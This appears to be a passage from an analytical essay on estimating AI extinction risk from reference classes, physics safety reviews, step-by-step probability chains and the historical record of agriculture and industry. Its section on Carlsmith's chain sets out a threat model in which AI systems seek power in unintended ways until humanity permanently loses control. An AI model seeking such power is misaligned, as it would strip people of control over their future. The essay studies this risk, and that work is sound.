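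He has little faith in existing AI systems as a comparison class. Few recorded incidents had killed anyone, so he had to guess the shape of the distribution to estimate the chance of 8 billion deaths. No distribution he tried fitted the data. Some gave a probability of zero and others about 1 in 10,000 a year.

Different ways of combining and interpreting the reference classes give estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

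### What drives the spread

Much of the spread comes from a few decisions, starting with which animals count as newly dominant. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, which gives an estimate of 50%. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. He therefore also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great apes, which gives 6.25%, or by the 450 species of primates, which gives 0.11%. If he counts the genera of large animals that humans wiped out instead of the species, the 50% rises to 67%. All these figures come from one event, the spread of humans, so dividing by 450 redescribes that event without adding evidence about what a more intelligent species does. Humans are the only relevant case if the danger comes from being the most intelligent species.

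The human-based estimates also depend on how quickly AI would change the world. The extinctions of large animals took about 36,000 years. If AI moved at the pace of a biological species, almost none of the damage would happen in the first fifty years, so the estimates would be close to zero. If the pace depends on how much computation a mind has performed, Freitas-Groff calculates that all of the damage could happen in those fifty years. He gives each assumption half the weight.

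For inventions, the record contains no extinctions, so the estimate depends only on the prior and the number of past cases. Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys's version of the rule of succession. His highest estimate, 6.33%, corresponds to about seven past inventions that could have looked as if they might end humanity, and his lowest, 0.61%, to about eighty. With eighty inventions, Haldane's prior would give about 0.015%. The record can't rule out much higher risks. Even if each such invention had a 49% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving seven of them.

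The range for products depends on what counts as a serious defect. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, but Freitas-Groff estimates the chance that a defect kills a given car's owner at about 1 in 27 million. Which figure is relevant to AI depends on whether a serious flaw in a superhuman system would be more like a faulty airbag or a fatal crash, and that is a large part of what people disagree about.

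The method of averaging has an even larger effect. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Across all five classes, Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates average 3.75% with ordinary averages and 0.032% with geometric means, more than a hundred times lower. A geometric mean is zero if any estimate is zero, so he first replaces zeros with the next-lowest figure. This replacement makes the geometric mean for existing AI systems higher than the ordinary average.

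The right average depends on how the classes relate to the risk. If one class is the right guide and we don't know which, we should multiply each estimate by the chance that its class is the right one and add up the results, which gives the ordinary average. If all the classes give noisy estimates of the same risk, with errors that multiply it up or down, the geometric mean makes more sense. The first case seems closer to the truth here, because people who compare AI with a dominant species disagree about what AI is with people who compare it with a consumer product. That favours the ordinary average, which is the higher figure, though it still depends on the judgments behind each class.

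### Trading classes back and forth

Critics call the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". One side points out that no invention has ever wiped out humanity, and the other replies that the arrival of humans wiped out half of all large animal species. Neither side has a rule for deciding which comparison is better.

Freitas-Groff agrees that past cases are compatible with a wide range of probabilities, but he thinks comparing with them is still useful. Some classes of cases are more plausible than others, and the spread of results suggests what range is reasonable. It also shows which comparisons someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability. He finds that estimates in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, fit the classes well. An estimate far above that requires relying heavily on what humans did to large animals.

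A very low estimate also needs defending. Suppose someone rejects the comparison with species and divides all the weight between threatening inventions (3.94%) and known extinction threats (0.005%). To get an ordinary average below 0.1%, they would have to give the known threats more than 97% of the weight. They may have good reasons, but they would need to explain why the invention class deserves almost no weight, or why its estimate is far too high.

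However, the spread is less informative than it looks, because it depends on which classes one person thought of and how he chose to measure them. Someone else could widen it by adding classes or narrow it by dropping the less plausible ones. The spread gives us more reason to think that a confident view needs support from outside the reference classes than to think that the true risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

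### Using a base rate to end a debate

Yudkowsky recommends the outside view for Christmas shopping, but in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he objects to people invoking it to cut off debate. He thinks ending debate is justified only when existing knowledge settles the question, as a series of replicated experiments that directly tested it might.

This is a fair complaint about anyone who cites a base rate and refuses to discuss the details. The students in Buehler's study had no reason to think their next essay would be different from the previous ones, but people who worry about a new technology usually give reasons why it is different, and citing a base rate doesn't address those reasons. The complaint applies equally to an optimist who says that people have always feared new machines and to a pessimist who says that dominant species always crowd out the others.

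Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes should serve only as a starting point. He cites the forecasting researchers Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who found that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose new evidence is five times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Someone who starts with a 3.75% probability of extinction has odds of about 1 to 26, which the evidence raises to 5 to 26, or about 16%. Someone who starts at 0.032% ends at about 0.16%.

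The two still differ by a factor of a hundred, so the choice of reference class matters just as much when a conversation starts with a base rate. Starting with a base rate does require people to say how strong their other evidence is. To get from 0.032% to an even chance, someone would need evidence about 3,000 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't.

### An event like no other

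Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that the accuracy of a forecast based on past cases is limited by how closely the process that produced those cases resembles the one that will produce the new case. Coin tosses fit best, because each toss works just like the last. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast this way. By 2015, no country had left the eurozone, but Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could still be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

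They think human extinction from AI is much further along the scale than any of these. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They argue that we can learn nothing about either from extinct animals, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents, but they accept that we can still draw qualitative insights from past breakthroughs and disasters.

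Similarity is a matter of degree, so one reply is to weight each class of past cases by how closely its causes resemble those of the new case. Freitas-Groff considers how closely the extinctions of animals caused by humans resemble what superhuman AI might do. Humans wiped out other species through hunting, disease and habitat destruction, and superhuman AI might do none of these things. He answers that all three are examples of a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that AI could do that too.

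This makes the comparison fit better, but only by describing the cause so broadly that it omits the details. The two sides dispute whether AI would disregard humans at all. People also design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. Weighting classes by their causes requires a theory of how the new technology will behave, and the weights are unreliable if that theory is wrong.

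Looking at causes can still be more informative than a single base rate. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. One possible explanation is that animals in Africa and Eurasia had time to adapt as humans slowly became better hunters. If so, how fast a new kind of intelligence arrives may matter as much as how intelligent it is. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this class of cases as a source of probabilities, but they allow qualitative insights of this kind.

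The objection is convincing against anyone who presents 3.75% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is low, since a lack of good comparisons isn't evidence of safety. The same objection applies to hopeful comparisons, such as the argument that AI will raise living standards because agriculture and industry eventually did. Someone who thinks AI is too unusual to compare with the fate of other species should explain why agriculture and industry are better guides.

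### From catastrophe to net value

We couldn't tell whether a technology will be net positive even from a perfect reference class for extinction. In the earlier example with outcomes worth +10 and −200, the break-even chance of catastrophe was about 4.8%, well inside Freitas-Groff's range. The technology could therefore be well worth having or one we should refuse, depending on where in that range the true chance falls. His reference classes also provide no evidence about whether +10 is a reasonable figure for the benefits.

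He also estimates how much of the world's resources superhuman AI might come to control, based on comparisons such as the land humans occupy and the assets of companies and governments. The results range from 5% to 60%, far higher than his figures for extinction. But these estimates don't measure harm. Governments control a large share of national income, and many people are better off for it. Freitas-Groff notes that an AI takeover could in theory increase human potential.

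A reference class for net value would have to meet several demanding conditions. We would need to choose its members by features that people could see in advance. A list of technologies that historians now call transformative leaves out those that seemed as likely to be transformative but failed, and those that societies rejected. For each member, we would need to estimate how the world would have gone without it, for the same population, over a comparable period and by the same values. We would also need the size of each gain or loss, not just a count of successes and failures.

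New medicines come closer to this than most technologies, because they go through trials and regulators keep recording harms after approval. Of the new drugs that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% had a safety problem that emerged later, but manufacturers withdrew about 1.35% for safety reasons. These drugs had already passed tests of whether they worked and were safe enough to sell, while no similar process has screened the technologies that might transform a whole society.

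Even for ordinary projects, net value is much harder to forecast than cost. Flyvbjerg found that estimated benefit-cost ratios, especially for railways, were often off by a factor of several, because errors in forecasting passenger numbers added to errors in forecasting construction costs. The railway forecasters had decades of data on earlier railways and broadly agreed on what a railway was for.

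## Estimating risk from theory alone

People can sometimes calculate a risk from theory when there are no past cases. Physicists have done this to judge whether an experiment could destroy the world. If theory alone can justify confidence about an unprecedented event, it should do so in physics, whose laws are among the best tested in science.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, when physicists met in Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nitrogen, the reaction could spread around the planet. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, consulted the physicist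 Arthur Compton, and they agreed that they needed further experiments. Hans Bethe calculated that ignition was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would cool. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if heating outpaces this loss. Where the physicists didn't know something, they assumed the worst; one version treated nitrogen nuclei as fusing whenever they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. In the 1950s, experiments at Oak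 Ridge National Laboratory showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed.

This calculation produced a safety margin rather than a probability. The writer Pearl Buck reported a probability later, after interviewing Compton in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have given such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high. The figure therefore probably did not come from a calculation. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times lower, so at least one account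 has miscopied the figure.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Similar fears arose in the 1990s about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examined three ways a collision might cause disaster. It might create a black hole. It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Or it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself.

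The reviewers found that gravity in these collisions would be far too weak to make a black hole. They thought theory alone couldn't give a firm limit on the risk that empty space would collapse, so they looked at cosmic rays, particles from space that have been colliding for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk.

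Experts thought all four conditions for a dangerous strangelet were unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would need a negative charge to attract ordinary nuclei. The Moon has also survived about 10²⁸ collisions between cosmic-ray iron and iron on its surface.

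Using the Moon's survival to set an upper limit on the risk requires assumptions about how strangelets would form and move. Kent reports that the reviewers' limits ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ over RHIC's ten-year life, depending on these assumptions. With six billion people alive, a limit of 10⁻⁵ still allows an expected toll of up to 60,000 deaths. An earlier draft said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but the reviewers withdrew this after Kent objected. He stresses that these figures are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The reviewers relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets are impossible.

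*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes another gap in the argument from survival. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroyed planets, all observers would find their own planet intact. This bias is called an *observation selection effect*. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed it out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it using estimates of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year.

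CERN, the European physics laboratory, ordered its own review before it switched on the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already done the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. But anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and might pass straight through the planet, while a collider could create something slow enough to remain. The reviewers expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays, without visible harm. If black holes were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The case for safety therefore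 didn't depend on any one of these arguments.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15 (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

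*Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) shows that the usual explanation, repeated by both Nielsen and Ord and colleagues, is false. In that account, the designers treated lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, as inert, when fast neutrons can turn it into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time, and their estimate of how readily it makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when scientists at Los Alamos ran the test through modern computer models, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and colleagues at another weapons laboratory got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

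The atmospheric ignition calculation deserves more trust than the Castle Bravo yield prediction, which was wrong by a factor of 2.5, mainly because the ignition question was easier. Castle Bravo's designers were as capable as the physicists who studied ignition and used much of the same physics. But they had to get every important process roughly right to predict the yield, while the ignition physicists only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and could exaggerate the danger wherever they were unsure. An error as large as Castle Bravo's could have wiped out a margin of 1.6, but it wouldn't have closed the gap between millions of degrees and 100 billion.

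### The chance that the argument is wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Physicists make mistakes far more often than that. A calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*, and the possibility that it isn't is called *model uncertainty*. Ord and colleagues account for it with a standard rule of probability. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

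P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if so. The total is

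10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise calculation would hardly help. If the report had said one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They suggest looking separately for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day didn't include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software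 used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Small chances of error also add up. The limit on the risk in one strangelet argument was about 2 in a billion per year, but the argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

Doubt about an argument raises an estimate that is close to zero, because there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. With a moderate estimate, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. If the report had put the risk at 10%, allowing for the same flaws would change it only to 9.99%. Doubt likewise lowers estimates close to 100%. Suppose someone has an argument that a new technology is 99.9% likely to cause extinction, and we think the argument has a 90% chance of being sound. If we would put the risk at 20% without the argument, our overall estimate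 is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 92%.

Others worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Using independent arguments can also reduce the chance that all of them are flawed. If two such arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million.

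The method's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. In the example, lowering that estimate from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total risk to about two in a billion, close to the report's original figure. The RHIC reviewers gave a reason to prefer a low estimate when they pointed out that a loophole in the cosmic-ray argument wouldn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely to exist. Someone who doubts the proof of safety still needs some reason to think the danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that no model can be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The formula therefore gives us good reason to reject a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

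### Why asteroids are easier than societies

Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids with some confidence, for reasons that rarely apply to new technologies. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular pattern, which they can extend to sizes nobody has seen strike. They can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. The method also predicts how often small impacts happen, so astronomers would notice if it were badly wrong. Finally, publishing a forecast doesn't affect an asteroid's path.

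Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can model the risk from AI this way, because it depends on technical progress and governance rather than on a purely physical system. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimate how much the brain performs. Both the assumption and the estimate are much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and neither helps predict whether people would lose control of the AI. The risk also depends on how people react to the technology. A published warning might lead a government to impose safeguards that prevent the disaster, or lead a rival to speed up.

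When several incomplete models are available, people can easily choose one that gives the answer they expect. Ord and colleagues note that an advocate may lean towards finding safety and a protester towards finding danger.

### Chains of steps

When they have no theory to calculate from, some researchers break a prediction into steps and estimate the probability of each. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021). He considers AI systems that can outperform humans at important tasks, make plans and understand what power over people would allow them to do. He estimates the chance that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

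| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making safe ones is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
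| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's result was therefore about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Splitting the estimate into steps makes it easy to see where people disagree and to update the answer. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and someone who now treats the first step as certain and leaves the others unchanged gets 7.9%. But small changes to every step can change the result a lot. Lowering all six probabilities by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising the first five by ten points and the last to 99% gives 12.5%. Few people could say which of these sets of numbers is best, yet the results differ by a factor of almost eight.

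The number of steps also affects the estimate. Three steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 73%, six give 53% and twelve give 28%. At 80% each, the results are 51%, 26% and 7%. Someone who wants a low estimate can get one by adding steps, even if each step seems likely.

Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee for president. Giving each a 50% chance put the total at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that people rarely give a step a probability as high as 99%, even when it deserves one. They also forget to update on the success of earlier steps. A candidate who has survived four stages he was expected to fail is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the fifth should rise. A list of required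 steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI that seeks power, so it leaves out, for example, a war in which people use AI weapons.

Splitting a prediction into steps doesn't itself bias the estimate. If people correctly estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened, the product is exactly the probability that all of them happen. The errors come from the numbers people choose, and people can also overestimate the probability when they don't split a prediction up. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found that most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each one back, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. A detailed story about a disaster can similarly seem more likely than it is,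 and writing out the steps is a good way to correct this.

A useful check is to write the opposite outcome as a chain. A pessimist could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive superhuman AI, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that we have a 74% chance of disaster. If someone's chain for catastrophe gives 5% and their chain for survival gives 26%, their estimates are inconsistent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. They have to decide which steps they misjudged, or whether some of the steps weren't necessary.

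### The empiricist objection

Some critics reject such arguments even when the numbers are carefully chosen. Following the philosopher David Hume, they hold that we learn what causes what from experience, and that reasoning about causes is unreliable where we have little experience. History gives them some support, since people living through earlier upheavals rarely foresaw the results. These critics consider a long argument about machines that nobody has built a series of untested guesses, and they think researchers should experiment with existing systems instead.

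The physicists' record partly supports the objection. They wanted measurements of nitrogen fusion, and they used cosmic-ray data where theory gave no firm limit. Their strongest arguments stayed close to observations. The Castle Bravo calculation, which went well beyond what anyone had measured, was badly wrong. But the ignition report shows that theory can give the right answer before the key measurements exist, if the margin is large and the assumptions are cautious.

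*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decisions often can't wait for better evidence. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in cold weather. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing also has consequences, people have to work with rough probabilities drawn from expert judgment. This is a good reason to consider such estimates, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

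A lack of experience doesn't justify a very low estimate either. Suppose someone says the risk from AI is negligible because nobody has evidence for it, but accepts a 10% chance that later evidence will justify putting it at 5%. Their estimate today should be the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by probability, so it can't be below 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. To go lower, they need a reason to think such evidence won't turn up.

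Some empiricists conclude that developers should build stronger AI, under strict rules, so that researchers can see whether it is dangerous. This could work for dangers that first appear in a mild form, as many software faults do, but not for a danger that first appears as a catastrophe. That is why, before setting off an atomic bomb, the physicists of 1942 wanted to know whether it could ignite the air.

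## The historical record of transformative technologies

Many people who expect a new technology to be net positive rely on history rather than theory. They argue that technology has made people richer, healthier and longer-lived so far, so a new technology probably will too. Even some people who worry about human extinction, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, agree that long-term progress has tended to improve lives.

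The argument from history works only if past technologies were net positive and the next one resembles them. Agriculture and industrial power are the closest precedents. Most people alive today are better off because of both, but many people who lived through the changes seem to have been worse off.

### Agriculture

People in the Near East began farming about 12,000 years ago, and farming fed far more people than hunting and gathering. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates to track settlement in the central Mediterranean. Settlement activity rose sharply when farming arrived there about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later.

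Early farmers were often shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. Children who are often ill or hungry grow less, so archaeologists use adult height as a rough measure of childhood health. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found that height declined in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, though in some places it stayed the same or rose. In western Europe, some studies estimate the drop at about 10 cm.

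Part of that drop may be genetic, because farmers moved into Europe and replaced much of the earlier population. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than hunter-gatherers. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the gap was 2.8 cm, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time if there were no real difference. The sample included only 23 hunter-gatherers, and the DNA predictions explained only about 8% of the variation in height. These results are much weaker evidence of harm than a 10 cm drop would be.

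The decline in height may also have begun before farming. Parkinson and colleagues found that average height in the central Mediterranean had been falling for thousands of years before farming, and that the fall sped up about 9,000 years ago, still before farmers arrived. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports that people were getting smaller before agriculture in many other regions too.

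Teeth provide separate evidence. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave defects in the enamel, and *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* cites a finding that the rate of these defects rose from about 40% to 70% in the Nile Basin when farming began. Early farmers in central Germany also had a fair amount of tooth decay, which *A Healthier Smile in the Past?* attributes partly to grain. Farmers depended on fewer foods, so a bad harvest could mean famine, and they lived in permanent settlements where infections spread easily. Hunter-gatherers seem to have had far fewer kinds of infectious disease, according to *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*, although infection was probably still their most common cause of death.

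Even clear marks on a skeleton are hard to interpret. The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that an illness that kills quickly leaves no trace in the bones. Finding more skeletons with damage can therefore mean that more people survived illness.

Evidence on height in Europe doesn't support the claim, sometimes made by pessimists, that agriculture made people less healthy for ten thousand years. Marciniak and colleagues found that people had regained about 2 cm, relative to their predicted heights, by the Copper Age and 3.3 cm by the Iron Age. The Copper Age began roughly a thousand years after farming reached much of Europe. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) links later growth in some regions to milk, which more adults had evolved to digest. But *Early Life Conditions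 and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes a gradual recovery in central and south-east Europe that took 6,000 years, or more than 200 generations.

Whether those 6,000 years were bad on balance depends on values as well as the skeletal evidence. There were many more people, but the average life may have been harder. Someone who thinks extra lives make the world better could call early farming net positive, while someone who cares about how well each person lives might not.

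### Industrial Britain

Historians have argued for more than a century about whether the Industrial Revolution initially helped British workers. In 1983 the economic historians Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' wages, adjusted for prices, nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein used new figures for earnings and prices and found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. The estimates differ partly because records of rents, prices and unemployment are incomplete.

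Robert Allen's later estimates are closer to Feinstein's. He calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, wages more than doubled and grew faster than output. On these figures, British workers eventually shared in the gains, but someone who started work in 1780 was unlikely to live that long.

Health may have worsened while wages were rising. Roderick Floud and colleagues studied the heights of military recruits and found that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. Critics reply that recruits weren't typical. When civilian jobs pay well, tall and healthy men have less reason to enlist, so the average recruit can get shorter even if the average man doesn't.

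The evidence on deaths is clearer. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy at birth in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, and didn't clearly pass its earlier level until the 1870s. Other historians doubt that the fall was so steep but agree that big industrial cities were deadly. Across England as a whole, life expectancy stayed at around 40 from the 1820s to the 1860s, so industry did not cause a national surge in deaths. Cities were also dangerous before there were factories. For much of the eighteenth century, London recorded more burials than baptisms.

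Another pessimistic claim, that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, is a large overestimate. Government inspectors counted about 420,000 people in textile factories in 1839, when the United Kingdom had about 26 million inhabitants. Industry of all kinds employed more than a third of *workers*, but most worked at home, in small workshops, in mines or on building sites.

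Figures for Britain also leave out many of the people its industry affected. British mills depended heavily on cotton grown by enslaved people in the United States. The number of people enslaved there rose from about 900,000 in 1800 to almost 4 million in 1860. Slavery had other causes and might have grown without the mills, but anyone who calls early industrialisation net positive for humanity, rather than for Britain, has to count these people.

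### Printing, lead, nuclear weapons and vaccines

Smaller technologies don't follow a single pattern. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type around 1450, and the economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities with a press by 1500 grew much faster over the next century than similar cities without one. Printers also spread witch-hunting manuals and Martin Luther's pamphlets. The religious wars that followed killed millions, but rulers had many other reasons to fight, and nobody knows how many of those deaths to attribute to printing.

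With leaded petrol, the benefits came before most of the harm. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run better. Refinery workers died in 1924, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but the United States didn't start phasing out leaded petrol until the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of the average American alive in 2015 by 2.6 points.

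Thomas Midgley, the engineer who discovered the lead additive, also helped develop the refrigerator coolants called CFCs. CFCs replaced gases that could poison people or catch fire, so they seemed like a clear improvement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987.

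After more than eighty years, it is still unclear whether nuclear technology is net positive. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 100,000 people. Nuclear power has probably saved many more lives by replacing coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. Nuclear weapons may also have prevented a third world war, but they could still cause one that kills billions. Any assessment has to include the probability of such a war, which nobody knows how to measure.

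Vaccines are the best example of early and lasting benefit. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. Researchers working with the World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in fifty years. There have been accidents, such as the batches of polio vaccine that killed ten Americans in 1955 because the manufacturer had failed to kill the virus. Leaded petrol, by contrast, caused harm in normal use.

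### Harm first, benefits later

Agriculture and industry suggest that the largest technological changes may harm most of the people who live through them and benefit only their descendants. If so, the argument from past progress, that AI will be like earlier revolutions, gives people alive today a reason to worry.

Such a pattern has a plausible explanation. Vaccines and clean water improve health directly, so they help almost at once. A technology that changes how people produce things or organise themselves often helps those who already have power. Farmers' stored grain could feed armies and was easy to tax, and early writing mostly served palaces and temples. The harm can also take time to appear. At first, agriculture brought more food, and industry brought jobs and cheap cloth. On this view, AI's usefulness to people today is only weak evidence about its later effects.

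The explanation was fitted to a few cases after the fact, however, and counterexamples are easy to find. Electric power changed production enormously without a period of harm comparable to early industrialisation. Leaded petrol and CFCs had the opposite timing, with quick benefits and delayed harm. Pessimists also extrapolate from the length of the bad periods. Agriculture's lasted thousands of years and industry's several decades, so AI's might last only a few years. But two cases can't establish a trend, and a short bad period could still include a catastrophe.

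If the pattern is real, a technology can be net negative over a short period and net positive over a longer one. Suppose each of the first four generations loses one unit of wellbeing and each later generation gains two. The total is zero after six generations and positive from the seventh. An optimist looking at ten generations and a pessimist looking at three could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the technology is net positive. As with Dimon's truckers, the total doesn't tell us whether it is fair for some people to lose while others gain.

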